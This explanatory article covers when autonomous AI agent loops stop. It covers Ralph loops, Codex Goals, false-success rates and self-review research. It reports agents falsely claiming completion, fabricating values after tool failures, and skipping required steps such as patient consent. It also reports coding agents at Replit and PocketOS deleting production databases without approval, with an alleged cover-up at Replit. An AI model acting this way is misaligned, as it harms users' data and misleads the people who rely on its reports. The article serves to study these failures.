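# Halt conditions, self-evaluation and silent failure in autonomous AI agent loops

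## What an agent loop is, and the two ways it can stop wrongly

An agent loop is a program that repeatedly gives an AI model its instructions and the results so far, carries out the actions the model chooses, and returns the new results to it. The model itself only produces text, so when it asks to run a command or change a file, ordinary code around the model, called the harness, does so. The model's next output can then depend on what happened. Engineers use "agent" loosely for the model and harness together. Programmers use agent loops to write and repair software, and companies use them to answer customers, issue refunds and update records.

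Every run needs a halt condition, which is a rule for ending or suspending it. The rule may concern success, failure, cost or lack of progress. In a conventional program, the programmer can usually state it exactly, such as "keep sorting until the list is in order". But an agent's task is given in plain language, such as "fix the failing tests" or "refund this customer", and nothing in the program defines when such a task is finished. So a person, a model or a piece of code has to check whether it is finished, and the check can be wrong.

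### One small task, turn by turn

Anthropic's documentation for its Agent SDK, a toolkit that contains the loop behind the coding agent Claude Code, follows the request "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts" from start to finish. The tests are small programs that run the code in that file and report whether it works as intended. The harness first assembles the context, which is all the text the model receives: the request, standing instructions and a description of the available tools.

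In the first turn, the model outputs a tool call, which is a request to run the tests. The harness runs them and adds the output, which shows three failures, to the context. In the second turn, the model requests the contents of auth.ts and its test file, and the harness supplies both. In the third turn, the model requests an edit to auth.ts and another run of the tests, and the three tests that failed now pass. In the fourth turn, the model outputs only a sentence reporting the fix. The harness ends the loop because this turn contains no tool call.

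OpenAI's coding agent Codex follows the same rule. Bolin (2026) explains in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* that the harness appends each tool result to the prompt and queries the model again until the model produces a message for the user. Bolin says this message signals a "termination state", at which the work is complete "from the agent's perspective", but the message may also be a follow-up question. The end of the loop therefore shows very little about the state of the task. In the auth.ts example, the closing sentence was true because the tests had just passed, but the loop would have ended the same way if the model had skipped the second test run and produced the same sentence.

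The harness can also end the run. A developer can cap the number of turns or the money spent, and when the run reaches the cap, the harness stops it and returns a named outcome, or terminal state, such as `error_max_turns`. Anthropic notes that a cap of two turns would have stopped the run above before the edit. With a cap of three, the tests would all have passed, but the model would have had no turn left for its closing sentence, and the harness would have returned an error even though the job was finished.

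### The Ralph loop

Geoffrey Huntley, a software developer, published the simplest agent loop in wide use in July 2025. Its name comes from Ralph Wiggum, a character in *The Simpsons*. Dex (2026), in *A Brief History of Ralph*, gives the whole of it, a single line for the command shell:

`while :; do cat PROMPT.md | npx --yes @sourcegraph/amp ; done`

The condition after `while` is always true, so the shell repeats everything between `do` and `done` until somebody interrupts it. Each repetition sends the text of the file PROMPT.md to Amp, a coding agent. Amp runs its own agent loop, which ends when it reaches a turn without a tool call. The shell then starts Amp again with the same prompt. Only the files on disk carry over to the new run, including code and notes from earlier runs. Dex sees this fresh start as the point of the technique, because each pass works on a small task in a context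 that isn't filled with old material.

Nothing in the line ends the loop. In August 2025 Dex set a Ralph loop to make a messy code base follow a written standard. The run halted only because Dex happened to check on it after six hours, saw a report that the work was finished, and stopped the loop by hand.

In December 2025 Anthropic released a plugin that builds the same repetition into Claude Code. According to Anthropic's *Ralph Loop* page, it relies on a stop hook, a piece of code that the harness runs whenever the model is about to finish. The hook blocks the exit and feeds the original prompt back in. Users can set `--max-iterations 10` to stop the loop after ten passes and `--completion-promise "DONE"` to stop it once the model prints DONE. Dex was disappointed, partly because the plugin keeps working in one session, so each pass no longer starts with a fresh context.

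The completion phrase is a weak halt condition because the hook only checks for the phrase and cannot inspect the work. It therefore relies on the model following an instruction. The plugin's command file, *Ralph Loop Command*, permits the phrase only when it is "completely and unequivocally TRUE" and forbids the model from making a false promise to get out of the loop, even when it is stuck. A LessWrong post, *Ralph Wiggum is bad and Anthropic should fix it*, objects to this wording for tasks that are impossible to complete. If the user has set no cap on such a task, the model can only continue forever or print a phrase that is false.

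### Too early and too late

A loop can stop before the work is done, or it can run on after the work is done or has become hopeless.

Early stopping is the more familiar complaint. The abstract of a March talk at the SoCal Linux Expo (2026) describes a user who sets an assistant to build something, goes for coffee, and comes back to find that it halted three steps in to ask whether it should continue. A user who must check in every five minutes gains little by delegating, but does at least know that the work is unfinished. An early stop does far more harm when the agent reports success in its closing message, because then nobody resumes the work and other people start to rely on it.

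A loop that runs too long wastes money and time, since every extra turn is another paid query to the model. It can also spoil work that was already good, which Huntley calls "overbaking". In his example, as Dex retells it, a loop left running too long added support for post-quantum cryptography (encryption meant to withstand quantum computers) to a project. Somebody then has to find and remove the unwanted addition.

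*I Accidentally Made Claude Ask Itself the Same Question 1,966 Times* is one user's account of a loop that kept running on a hopeless task. In January 2026, Sean K started the plugin with a vague request for a personal branding presence, no completion phrase, and an iteration limit of 0, which the plugin treats as unlimited. The counter reached 1,966 over some hours and the loop produced nothing. The request was too vague to act on, so the model kept asking for clarification. Each question ended a turn, and the hook then sent the same request again. The model was right to stop and ask, but the hook, designed to prevent early stops, turned each stop into another iteration.

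Making it harder for an agent to stop reduces premature exits but lengthens runs that should have been abandoned, and making it easier does the opposite. Some easily checked signs help identify the runs to abandon. In *Practical Loop Engineering*, Osmani (2026) suggests that a loop is probably making no progress when the agent issues the same command a third time and the result has not changed since the second.

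### A refund that never happened

The worst way for an agent to stop early is one that looks exactly like finishing. In *How to Evaluate Production AI Agents*, an article from Salesforce's engineering group, Banerjee imagines a customer who asks for a refund and receives the message "I have processed your refund." The customer leaves satisfied and the monitoring shows no errors, but someone later checks the billing system and finds the invoice still open, because the agent never called the refund tool.

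The imagined case is a false success, in which the agent reports completion but the state of the system shows otherwise. If the refund tool had crashed and ended the run, the failure would have been loud, and an engineer would have seen the error. If the agent had replied that it could not issue the refund and was passing the customer to a member of staff, the failure would have been honest, because the agent would have admitted that the task was not done.

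False success is one kind of silent failure, a failure that raises no error and leaves the run looking normal. Silent failures can also occur without a false statement. Banerjee also considers an agent that refunds the right invoice and truthfully reports the refund, but alters another customer's record without raising an error.

These definitions depend on the difference between a run's transcript, which holds every message and tool call, and its outcome, which is the state of the world when the run ends. An Anthropic guide to agent evaluation gives the example of a flight booking. The transcript may end with the agent saying that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

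False successes are common enough to matter. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) examined 1,730 failed runs from tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks that a program grades by the final state of the database. Advani used pattern-matching on the closing messages to classify 616 runs as false successes and 753 as honest failures; the other 361 fit neither class cleanly. Honest failures include runs that end with messages like "shall I proceed?", so the assistant that stopped to ask during the coffee break would count as one.

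Rodrigues, Rodrigues and Reddy G (2026) provide a second measurement, with a stricter test of the outcome, in *Done Is Not Correct*. They had four models write code for mechanical parts and measured each part against its specification. When the models wrote the code in one go, with no chance to measure the result, they claimed completion on 98% of 156 attempts, and only 64% of those claims were right. Most of the wrong claims came with code that produced no valid solid, which anyone opening the file would notice. In 22 attempts (14.1%), the part rendered properly but was wrong, for example because its bolt holes were misplaced. Rodrigues and colleagues call these silent failures. They are also false successes in Advani's sense, because the model claimed completion each time.

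### How often a check is wrong

The obvious remedy is a check, which is any test by code, a model or a person of whether the goal is met. Checks can also be wrong. A check's false acceptance rate is the share of wrong results it passes, and its false rejection rate is the share of correct results it rejects.

How far a pass can be trusted depends on the agent as well as on the check. Suppose an agent handles 100 refunds, 80 correctly and 20 wrongly. A check passes 5 of the 20 wrong ones, a false acceptance rate of 25%, and fails 8 of the 80 correct ones, a false rejection rate of 10%. Of the 77 refunds it passes, 5 are wrong, or about 6%. If a weaker agent handles 20 correctly and 80 wrongly, the same check, at the same error rates, passes 18 correct refunds and 20 wrong ones, so more than half of the refunds it passes are wrong.

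In a loop that ends when the check passes, a false acceptance ends the run too early, and a false rejection keeps the agent working after it has finished the task.

Even a check made of exact measurements can accept bad parts and reject good ones. Rodrigues and colleagues tightened their grading program partway through the study and regraded 519 attempts. Eighteen verdicts changed from pass to fail and none from fail to pass, so the older program had been accepting bad parts. The older program's false acceptance rate is not 18 in 519, because the 519 include the correct parts. The grading may also have rejected good parts, since a mechanical engineer on the team, who judged parts without seeing the program's verdicts, overturned 3 of 18 silent failures in the main data, excluding one task with ambiguous wording.

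Many checks produce a score, and the user chooses the threshold. The usual summary of such a detector is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that it ranks a random bad run above a random good one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0. Suppose two bad runs have suspicion scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three good runs have scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Of the six possible pairs of one bad run and one good run, the bad run scores higher in all except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

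The figure does not determine where to set the alarm threshold. A threshold of 0.7 catches one of the two bad runs and flags no good ones, while a threshold of 0.35 catches both but also flags a good run. For comparison, Advani found that language models asked to spot false successes in tau2-bench scored at most 0.65, while a simple classifier trained on word frequencies reached 0.83.

### Who decides that the loop is done

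Designers of agent loops can choose among four ways to decide when a run ends. The working agent can decide, as in the Goals feature of OpenAI's Codex and in loops that end when the agent takes a turn without a tool call. A second model can review the agent's work and send it back if the goal is not met, as with Claude Code's `/goal` command. The decision can depend on evidence from outside any model, such as a test result or a row in the billing database. Or the user can set limits beforehand on turns, money or time, which end the run whatever state the work is in.

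Real systems combine them, sometimes in a single command. Osmani quotes an example from the Claude Code team, a `/goal` command to raise a homepage's Lighthouse score to 90 or above and stop after five tries. Lighthouse is a program that measures web page quality, so the score comes from outside the model. When the working agent proposes to stop, an evaluator model compares the result with the goal. The five-try limit ends the run if the score never reaches 90.

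## How silent failures arise and spread

A check catches only the failures it covers, so the choice among these ways of stopping depends on where silent failures come from. Some begin when a tool returns bad data, and others when a model skips a step or a test leaves out part of what the user needed. Later steps can then treat the bad result as fact.

### A normal-looking result that is wrong

In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) tested agents in a sandbox with real files and databases, where they could make a chosen tool fail in any of nine ways. In one case, an agent had to add up the revenue in a table, but the tool that read the table returned only half of the rows and gave no error. The agent reported "total revenue across all rows: 32000.00", when the right figure was $48,750. Its sum was correct for the rows it had received. If someone had asked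 whether it was finished, it would have had to judge from the same half of the table.

Four agents attempted 30 tasks in the sandbox across 2,100 runs, each with a planned fault, and a separate model graded the final answers against the known truth. Depending on the agent, 6% to 26% of runs ended with a wrong or unsupported answer stated as fact. The kind of fault mattered more than the choice of model. When the tool returned a truncated but plausible result, agents gave a false answer in 38.3% of runs. When they lacked permission to read the data, they gave a false answer in 15.3% of runs and admitted they could not complete the task in 78.1%. Even DeepSeek-V4, the most reliable of the four, gave false answers in 27.2% of the runs with truncated data.

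Kaynar and colleagues call the mechanism silent ingestion, in which the agent accepts damaged data when it first arrives and builds an answer on it. To check that the content of the tool's result was responsible, they varied only that content and kept the task, the tool and the moment of failure the same. Agents gave false answers in 35.2% of runs after a misleading partial result, compared with 16.0% after an explicit denial. The weakest model, Llama-3.1-8B, gave false answers about as often in both cases.

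*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) measured whether agents notice faults in tool results. Six models treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials when a tool returned an explicit error, but in only 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value. The 58.8% overstates how often they detected wrong values, because they also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials in which nothing was wrong.

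The two experiments seem to conflict on whether reasoning helps, but they tested different things. Kaynar and colleagues varied the instructions given to the same models. When they stopped their agents from writing out their reasoning before acting, false answers rose from 17.3% to 25.6% of runs. Kraishan compared different models and found that those trained for long reasoning noticed faults less often than ordinary models from the same families, by 9.3 percentage points. Writing out its reasoning may give a model a chance to question a result, even if training for long reasoning doesn't make it more likely to do so.

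A service that is working as designed can return incomplete data. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) gives the example of a service that returns the first 1,000 of 10,000 records, which the agent then describes as "the records". *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) describes a related case in which the response has the standard web code for success but contains a wrong number.

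A tool can also return a correct result for a wrong query. *The Semantic Training Gap* (2026) describes a factory agent that was asked about defects at a bonding station. The model made up a plausible identifier for its database query, and the query returned no rows. The agent treated the empty result as evidence that the factory had recorded no failures, and reported that quality at the station was excellent. In a later experiment with 72 tool calls, the model made up 43% of the identifiers it used.

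### Invented content after a tool fails

Sometimes a tool returns nothing usable and the model makes up the missing value, whereas the agent in the revenue example had real rows to add up. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a customer who asks for an account balance. The tool reports success, but the balance field contains only the characters `#Zx!!`. An honest agent would say that the account service returned an unreadable value, but one that fabricates might answer, "The current balance is $4,182.30."

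Sethi and colleagues built a benchmark in which the model had to call a tool that never returned a usable answer. Under a prompt like those that companies use, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered dishonestly on 14.10% of the 688 items in the main analysis. It never did so when the tool's response was marked as an error, but it did so 45.3% of the time when the response was marked "ok" and the value had been blanked out. These figures probably overstate how often a customer would be deceived, because they include answers that just repeat the unusable text, such as "The current balance is #Zx!!."

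Agents sometimes invent answers even when they get a clear error message. Kaynar and colleagues' agents gave false answers in 15.3% of the runs in which they lacked permission. This may be because those tasks had several steps and the agents could access other data, which gave them more material for a false answer than a single lookup would.

The prompt may also give the model no obvious way to finish without returning a value. Sethi and colleagues read the standard prompts of nine agent frameworks (ready-made code for building agents) and found that none included instructions for handling a tool failure. When they added one sentence to their own prompt requiring the model to mark the retrieval OK or FAILED before answering, dishonest answers fell from 14.10% to 0.87%. So the model could usually recognise the failure when it had to choose between the two outcomes.

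### A required step left out

An agent can reach the right final state by a route that the user or the law forbids. *BABA-Bench* (2026) tests agents that act on behalf of patients. The agents reached every required outcome in 921 of 1,974 runs, but in 254 of those they broke at least one rule of procedure, which a check of the final records alone would miss. In 164 runs the agent lacked a permission it needed, most often the patient's consent.

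Sometimes an agent skips a required check. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes a task whose instructions required the agent to call a verification tool before continuing. The agent called no tools and made up the results.

The harm from a skipped step varies a great deal. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) covers 58 runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet that received perfect scores on tau2-bench, the customer-service benchmark that Advani used. In 48 of them, the agent broke a procedural rule. One recurring violation was doing sums in the text instead of calling the required calculator, as in "$248 + $259 = $507", which is correct. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) describes a worse case from the airline tasks in the same family of benchmarks, where an agent stated a total of $282 although the tool results implied $542, and still received full marks. A count of broken rules therefore overstates the damage, but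 the final score doesn't separate harmless violations from serious ones.

### A requirement the test does not cover

Software agents often stop when the tests pass, so they can miss faults the tests don't check for. Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in security in *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*. In one task, the agent had to fix code that built a system command from user input, which allowed an attacker to insert their own command. The agent limited the length of the input and renamed some variables but left the dangerous call in place. The tests passed because they used only harmless input.

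Bai and colleagues gave 150 Python tasks to seven agent frameworks, all running OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, and obtained 1,030 valid traces, or records of runs. They first checked that each program was valid code and passed the available functional tests. They then ran the passing programs through a security scanner and a scoring rule that estimated how easily an attacker could exploit them. These tools flagged 252 programs, and manual review confirmed 170 as silent failures.

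In 82 of the 170, the agent had left out a protection the task required, as in the example above. In 52 it had added a new weakness, such as a password written directly into the code. In the other 36 it had attempted a defence that an attacker could get around. These incomplete defences had the highest average exploitability score, 17.7, compared with 10.7 for missing protections. They may also mislead a later reader, who sees a safeguard in the code and assumes somebody has dealt with the problem.

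The 170 cases are 16.5% of the traces, but this percentage is not an estimate of how often agents write insecure code. Bai and colleagues chose later batches of tasks partly to fill gaps in their catalogue of failures, and they used a single small model from 2024. Flaws that neither the scanner nor the scoring rule flagged would also be missing from the count. The catalogue is better evidence of how code can pass its tests and still be unsafe.

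Changing the framework while keeping the model may not help much. On 26 tasks, at least three frameworks produced the same type of weakness, accounting for 107 of the 170 cases. The frameworks ran the same tasks with the same model, so the experiment cannot show whether the tasks or the model were responsible.

### How an error spreads

Four of the seven frameworks divide the work among several agents, which let Bai and colleagues trace a flaw from one agent to the next. In one task, a program had to return files that users requested. The planning agent listed two steps, reading the file and formatting the response, but did not mention that users must stay inside a permitted folder. The programming agent followed the plan and joined whatever the user typed to the folder's path. The reviewing agent confirmed that the program did everything in the plan and approved it, even though it let users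 read files outside the permitted folder.

Bai and colleagues report that reviewing agents rarely flagged the flaw in the confirmed cases of silent failure. This doesn't show how often reviewers catch flaws, because a flaw that a reviewer caught and sent back for repair would not have become one of those cases.

Errors also spread within a single agent's run, because each tool result stays in the context and can become input to the next call. *PlanBench-XL* (2026) tests agents on long tasks with many tools, some of which fail. Agents reused a failed tool's output as a value in a later call in 42.2% of cases when the output was plausible but false, and never when it was an explicit error message.

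One user lost files to this kind of error in July 2025. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178*, product manager Anuraag Gupta reported that Google's Gemini CLI, a coding agent, tried to create a folder and failed. The agent continued as if the folder existed and moved files into it one after another, which overwrote all but one of them. Checking that the folder existed before moving any files would have prevented the loss.

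Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, looked for such chains in 310 runs of an agent that diagnosed faults in IT systems. They labelled each run using a list of 14 failure types. Failed runs contained an average of 2.6 types with Gemini-3-Flash, 4.7 with Kimi-K2 and 5.3 with GPT-OSS-120B. Sebin and colleagues describe the GPT-OSS-120B result as cascading collapse, in which a small early mistake enters the context and later steps build on it. The counts are consistent with that explanation but don't prove it, because a weaker model could also make five unrelated mistakes in one run.

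In the analysis, the strongest predictor of failure was incorrect verification, where an agent declares success without properly checking it. Gemini-3-Flash reportedly showed 52% more of this behaviour in failed runs than in successful ones. The analysis classifies the behaviour inconsistently, first as a fatal flaw and later as one from which a run can recover. The figures support the weaker claim that poor checking is associated with failure, though some runs succeed despite it.

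Repeated steps were a poor sign of trouble. They appeared in over 90% of Kimi-K2's successful runs, since an agent may query the same measurement several times to see whether a service is recovering. This supports Osmani's condition that a loop is stuck only if the repeated command also returns the same result.

### Eight weeks in one production system

Benchmarks end when the task ends, so they cannot show how long a silent failure lasts or who eventually finds it. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) reports both for one working system, a personal assistant that runs about 40 scheduled jobs and sends the results to its owner's messaging apps. Between April 9 and June 2, 2026, Wu recorded 22 incidents in which the system failed while every automated indicator looked normal. Wu wrote a postmortem tracing each failure to its causes, then grouped the incidents by how the error had escaped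 notice.

| Class | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between computers | 1, plus 6 smaller events | A monitoring script worked in development but crashed on the production machine and stayed down for seven days |
| Wrong assumptions in the code | 4 | A component looked for a file in three wrong places, then ran without its filter for five days |
| Swallowed or diluted errors | 5 | A used-up quota reached the owner only as "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway" |
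| Chained hallucination and fabrication | 4 | A model turned error messages into a false news analysis |
| Missed operating steps and blind diagnostic tools | 8 | A finished job never ran because nobody had added it to the schedule |

The false news analysis began with one malformed character in text that the system had collected from the web. The character cut a request short, and the server returned an error. A logging function then wrote the error text to the channel that normally carried results, so the text ended up in a store of findings from the owner's notes. That night, a model instructed to look for connections among the findings received lines reading "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON" instead. It wrote a confident analysis of a nonexistent "Hugging Face platform crisis" (Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models), and the system sent this to the owner as a routine digest. The most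 important repair was to send log messages to a separate channel.

Wu calls this behaviour "fail-plausible", meaning that the system turns an internal error into coherent but false output. When ordinary software fails, the monitoring is usually blank or wrong. In these four incidents, the person receiving the output also got what looked like a good result.

The silent periods lasted from 13 hours to 60 days. In the 13-hour case, the agent saved its notes in a file called HEARTBEAT.md, accidentally using a name that the system reserved for a control file. The contents caused the model to answer every message with a short acknowledgement code, which another component removed before delivery, so the owner received no replies. In the 60-day case, the operating system blocked a backup job from writing to an external disk. It also blocked the tools Wu used to investigate. These returned empty output,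 which the diagnosis recorded as normal. The factory agent had made the same mistake with its empty query.

The system had 4,286 automated tests and 827 further checks on its configuration and behaviour. Wu reviewed the first 15 incidents and found that the existing checks would have fully prevented none and given partial warning of two. Twelve of the 15 involved something that no check had ever addressed. The checks Wu added afterwards would fully or largely prevent 13 of the 15 (87%) from recurring.

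The zero is less surprising than it sounds, because the collection included only incidents in which the automated indicators had stayed normal. This excluded any failure that the checks had stopped. The 87% depends on Wu's own judgement of checks that were designed with knowledge of the incidents. Wu did, however, test the new checks by deliberately breaking the system to see whether each one raised an alarm. One of these tests revealed that 67 older checks had been running empty code for months and passing every time.

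A person found about 70% of the silent failures by reading the system's output and noticing something odd, such as a digest that seemed shallow. Wu now sets aside 30 minutes a week for this reading. The share may be lower elsewhere, since Wu owns the system and reads its messages with unusual care. All the figures come from one system on one computer. Wu and Claude, the AI model that helped build the system, classified the incidents with no independent reviewer. The figures also exclude failures that were still undetected in June, so the longest silent failure may have lasted more than 60 days.

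### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who founded the SaaStr community for software entrepreneurs, was building a web application with the coding agent of the software development platform Replit. According to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, he told the agent to freeze the code after nine days of working with it. He came back to find that it had erased the application's live production database of business contacts.

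The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback, which restores an earlier copy of the data, would not work. Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data manually. If he had believed the agent, he might have given up on data that still existed. According to SFist (2025), Lemkin also claimed that the agent fabricated reports and user data to cover up what it had done.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it "unacceptable". He announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from production ones, improve its rollback system and add a mode in which the agent can only plan. The alleged cover-up, by contrast, rests on Lemkin's account and screenshots. The screenshots include a message from the agent that it "panicked", but a model's later explanation is also generated text and cannot establish why it deleted the data. Fortune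 also reports that the rollback claim may have been a mistake rather than a deception, because the agent may have lacked information about its recovery options.

### How damage grows with time

When an agent runs unattended, the damage from ordinary errors depends on how long they go unnoticed. A simple estimate is:

wrong actions = actions per hour × share wrong × hours until detection

Suppose an agent issues 50 refunds an hour and 6% are wrong, roughly the share that the check missed in the earlier refund example. The expected number of wrong refunds is 50 × 0.06 × 8 = 24 if somebody notices after 8 hours, and 1.5 if somebody notices after 30 minutes. To get the same reduction without faster detection, the company would have to cut the share of wrong refunds from 6% to below 0.4%.

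Late detection also makes the repair harder. After 8 hours, someone has to find the 24 wrong refunds among 400, while after 30 minutes they have only 25 refunds to check. If the agent ran day and night at the same rate, a failure that went undetected for 13 hours would produce 39 wrong refunds, and one that went undetected for 60 days would produce 4,320.

The estimate treats errors as independent and equally harmful, so it is too low when later steps reuse a wrong value and of little use when a single action does most of the harm. On April 24, 2026, according to Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given*, the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms. The same call to the company's cloud provider also deleted the backups. *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds*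 (Farrant, 2026) reports that no human had approved the action. Detection after 30 minutes would have been far too late, and only a control that acted before the call could have prevented the deletion.

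## Letting the working agent decide when it is done

The agent that does the work usually has more information about it than any reviewer. It has read the files, received every tool result and tried the approaches that failed. Letting it decide also saves the user from writing a check for each task, which helps with requests such as finding out why a test fails intermittently. Because the judgement comes from the model, a better model should improve every loop that relies on that judgement, without changing the harness.

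The main objection is that the agent judges its work from the same context in which it did the work, as with the half-read revenue table. Anthropic has also found that agents tend to praise their own work.

### How a Codex Goal runs

OpenAI added Goals to Codex at the end of April 2026. The feature gives the model a tool to declare the goal complete, which ends the run. Willison (2026), in *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal*, describes Goals as OpenAI's version of the Ralph loop, and gihyo.jp (2026) reports that the feature left its experimental phase on May 21.

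OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex* gives this example:

`/goal Reduce p95 latency below 120 ms without regressing correctness tests`

Codex stores the goal, its status and any budget with the thread, which is one conversation and its history. According to OpenAI's *Prompting*, the goal's text serves as both the starting prompt and the completion criteria.

The first turn runs like any other. Suppose the model measures 180 ms, changes the code, measures 135 ms and ends the turn with a progress message. An ordinary session would now wait for the user. With a goal, the harness checks that the goal is active and within budget, no other work is pending in the thread, and no user message is waiting. If so, it sends a continuation prompt that restates the objective and starts another turn.

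The continuation prompt also requires the model to compare the objective with concrete evidence, such as benchmark output, test results or changed files, before it declares completion. The model should keep working if the latency is 135 ms, or if it falls to 115 ms but a correctness test now fails. If the benchmark will not run, the model should report the obstacle instead of claiming success.

Codex also has a safeguard against the kind of loop in which an agent asked the same question 1,966 times. If an automatic turn contains no tool call, the harness does not start another. An agent that can only ask for clarification therefore soon stops and waits for an answer.

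The model can start a goal and mark it complete, but only the user or the system can pause, resume or clear it. When the budget runs out, the system marks the goal as budget-limited, and the model should summarise its progress and stop. CSDN, a Chinese site for developers, quotes a tool description that also lets the model mark a goal "blocked", but only if the same obstacle has persisted for at least three consecutive turns and no meaningful progress is possible unless the user or something outside the thread changes. 60ke, in *OpenAI Codex /goal 源码级剖析*, likewise finds that "complete" and "blocked" are the only statuses the model can set on an existing goal. The "blocked" status lets a stuck agent stop without falsely claiming to have finished, which the Ralph plugin's completion phrase does not.

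The audit is harder to rely on than these controls. OpenAI writes that a goal should not be considered complete just because the model believes it is "probably done". On another page, *Follow a goal*, OpenAI writes that Codex stops when it is "confident it has reached the stopping condition", and that users can treat the goal as a background task that needs no monitoring. The two descriptions agree only if the model's confidence matches the evidence. In the published descriptions, the requirement for evidence is an instruction to the model, so the model both carries out the audit and decides whether the work has passed.

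### Goals in a search for software bugs

Trail of Bits, a security company, used Goals to look for bugs in widely used open-source software. Its report, *How we use /goal to find bugs in Patch the Planet* (2026), is favourable, though the company ran the project jointly with OpenAI. One engineer's system, built on Goals, found every bug the company submitted to the Rust programming language, including two that Rust has since patched.

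The failures in the report show how much the stated goal matters. The worst prompt was "find bugs in [X]", because it gave the model no criterion for finishing. In some runs the model kept going and reported bugs with no practical importance. In others it stopped early and reported finding none. Engineers began treating "no bugs found" as an intermediate result and changed the goal to say that the search should continue.

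A very precise goal did not work either. When the engineers supplied the exact cause of a known bug and asked for similar ones, Codex found nothing. A single sentence describing the class of bug led to many finds, nine of which the company reported. Asking for two outcomes in one goal also caused trouble. In the compression library zlib, Codex kept searching the same part of the code, so the engineers added a requirement to cover more of the code. Codex then focused on coverage and searched poorly for bugs. Separate sessions for five promising areas, plus one unrestricted session, worked much better.

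Codex also tended to skip parts of a code base even when told to read all of it. Trail of Bits therefore built a tool, aicov, that records which lines the model has read, so that they didn't have to rely on the agent's own account. In the Rust system, two models had to approve each candidate bug, and a person filtered the results before submission. The system's success is evidence that Goals can keep an agent searching productively, but the working agent did not make the final decision about what counted as a bug.

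### Early experiments with self-review

Well before coding agents were common, researchers tested whether a model could improve its own answer. In *Self-Refine* (2023), Madaan and colleagues had one model write an answer, criticise it and rewrite it using the criticism. The cycle repeated until the model found nothing more to change or reached a fixed number of rounds. Across seven tasks, including writing dialogue and improving code, the revised answers scored about 20 percentage points higher on average. Scores on mathematics problems barely rose, because the model usually found nothing wrong with its first answer.

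Huang and colleagues explained part of the difference between this result and more optimistic ones in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023). Some earlier experiments stopped the revisions as soon as the model's answer matched the known correct one, so a right answer was never changed and accuracy could not fall. An agent on a real task has no such answer to check against. When Huang and colleagues withheld the correct answers, the model sometimes replaced right answers with wrong ones. GPT-4's accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of self-review.

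The result applies less directly to current coding agents, which can get feedback from outside the model by running tests between attempts. An agent working towards the latency goal can run the benchmark and see that 135 ms misses the 120 ms target. It still has to judge whether the benchmark measures what the user cares about, and it may have no feedback on that. Since 2023, researchers have also begun to train models specifically to decide when to stop.

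### Training a model to know when it has enough

*CaRT* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2025) studies how a model decides whether it has enough information to answer, a decision that comes before many halts. Its main example is a medical interview, where each question may reveal the symptom that settles the diagnosis, but also takes time, and irrelevant answers can mislead the model.

Their objective makes the trade-off explicit. If the model stops after step t, its score is:

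score = γᵗ × quality of the answer at that point

Here γ is a number no greater than 1 that makes later answers worth less. Suppose γ is 0.95 and a diagnosis would be right 40% of the time after 4 questions, 80% after 8 and 82% after 16. The scores are about 0.33, 0.53 and 0.36, so the model should stop after the eighth question. Recognising this point is difficult because the model doesn't have the percentages.

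Liu and colleagues built training examples from simulated interviews in which GPT-4o played the doctor. After each answer, another model attempted the diagnosis 50 times from the conversation so far, and the share of correct attempts measured how much the conversation had revealed. When an answer raised this share by at least 50 percentage points, the interview up to that point became an example of when to stop. They then had GPT-4o replace the last question with others until one left the share below 30%, which gave them a nearly identical interview in which the model should continue. GPT-4o also wrote a reason for each decision, and they trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on both the decisions and the reasons.

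When Liu and colleagues trained the same model on ordinary examples instead of the pairs, it became more likely to stop as an interview grew longer, regardless of what the patient had said. With the pairs, it became much more likely to stop just after the decisive answer in the three conversations they plot. On new problems, CaRT led to more correct diagnoses than a fixed rule that stopped after the same average number of questions. Its advantage was smaller for skin conditions, which differed from the training cases, but there the untrained model and the one trained on ordinary examples did worse than the fixed rule.

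The evidence for the written reasons is mixed. In a test on 102 interviews, half of them altered to remove the decisive answer, the untrained model chose correctly in 56.7% of cases. A model trained on pairs without reasons reached 84.9%, but the full method, which adds the reasons, reached only 66.3%. Liu and colleagues argue that the reasons help the model form internal representations that generalise better. Their evidence comes partly from a small classifier tested on about 30 interviews, with wide and overlapping margins of error.

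CaRT also differs from having an agent judge its own work. In the medical test, one model asked the questions and another decided when to stop. Training required problems with known diagnoses, so the second model needed outside evidence to learn when to stop, even though it ran without that evidence once trained. It also had to judge only whether it had enough information, whereas an agent that issues refunds must also judge whether its actions worked.

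### Asking agents how far they have got

*The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) examined 17 widely used agent frameworks and found that 13 normally let the model decide when a run ends. The model signals the end with an agreed phrase, a turn without a tool call, or a call to a special finishing tool. Three other frameworks decide in their own code, and the documentation of the remaining one did not make clear which method it uses. Wang and colleagues chose the frameworks to cover different kinds of software, so the counts do not estimate how common each method is in general.

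In the source code of OpenHands, a coding agent, a reply without a tool call sets the run's status to FINISHED, although there is a separate status called STUCK. An agent that stops halfway to say that it cannot continue could therefore be recorded as having completed the task.

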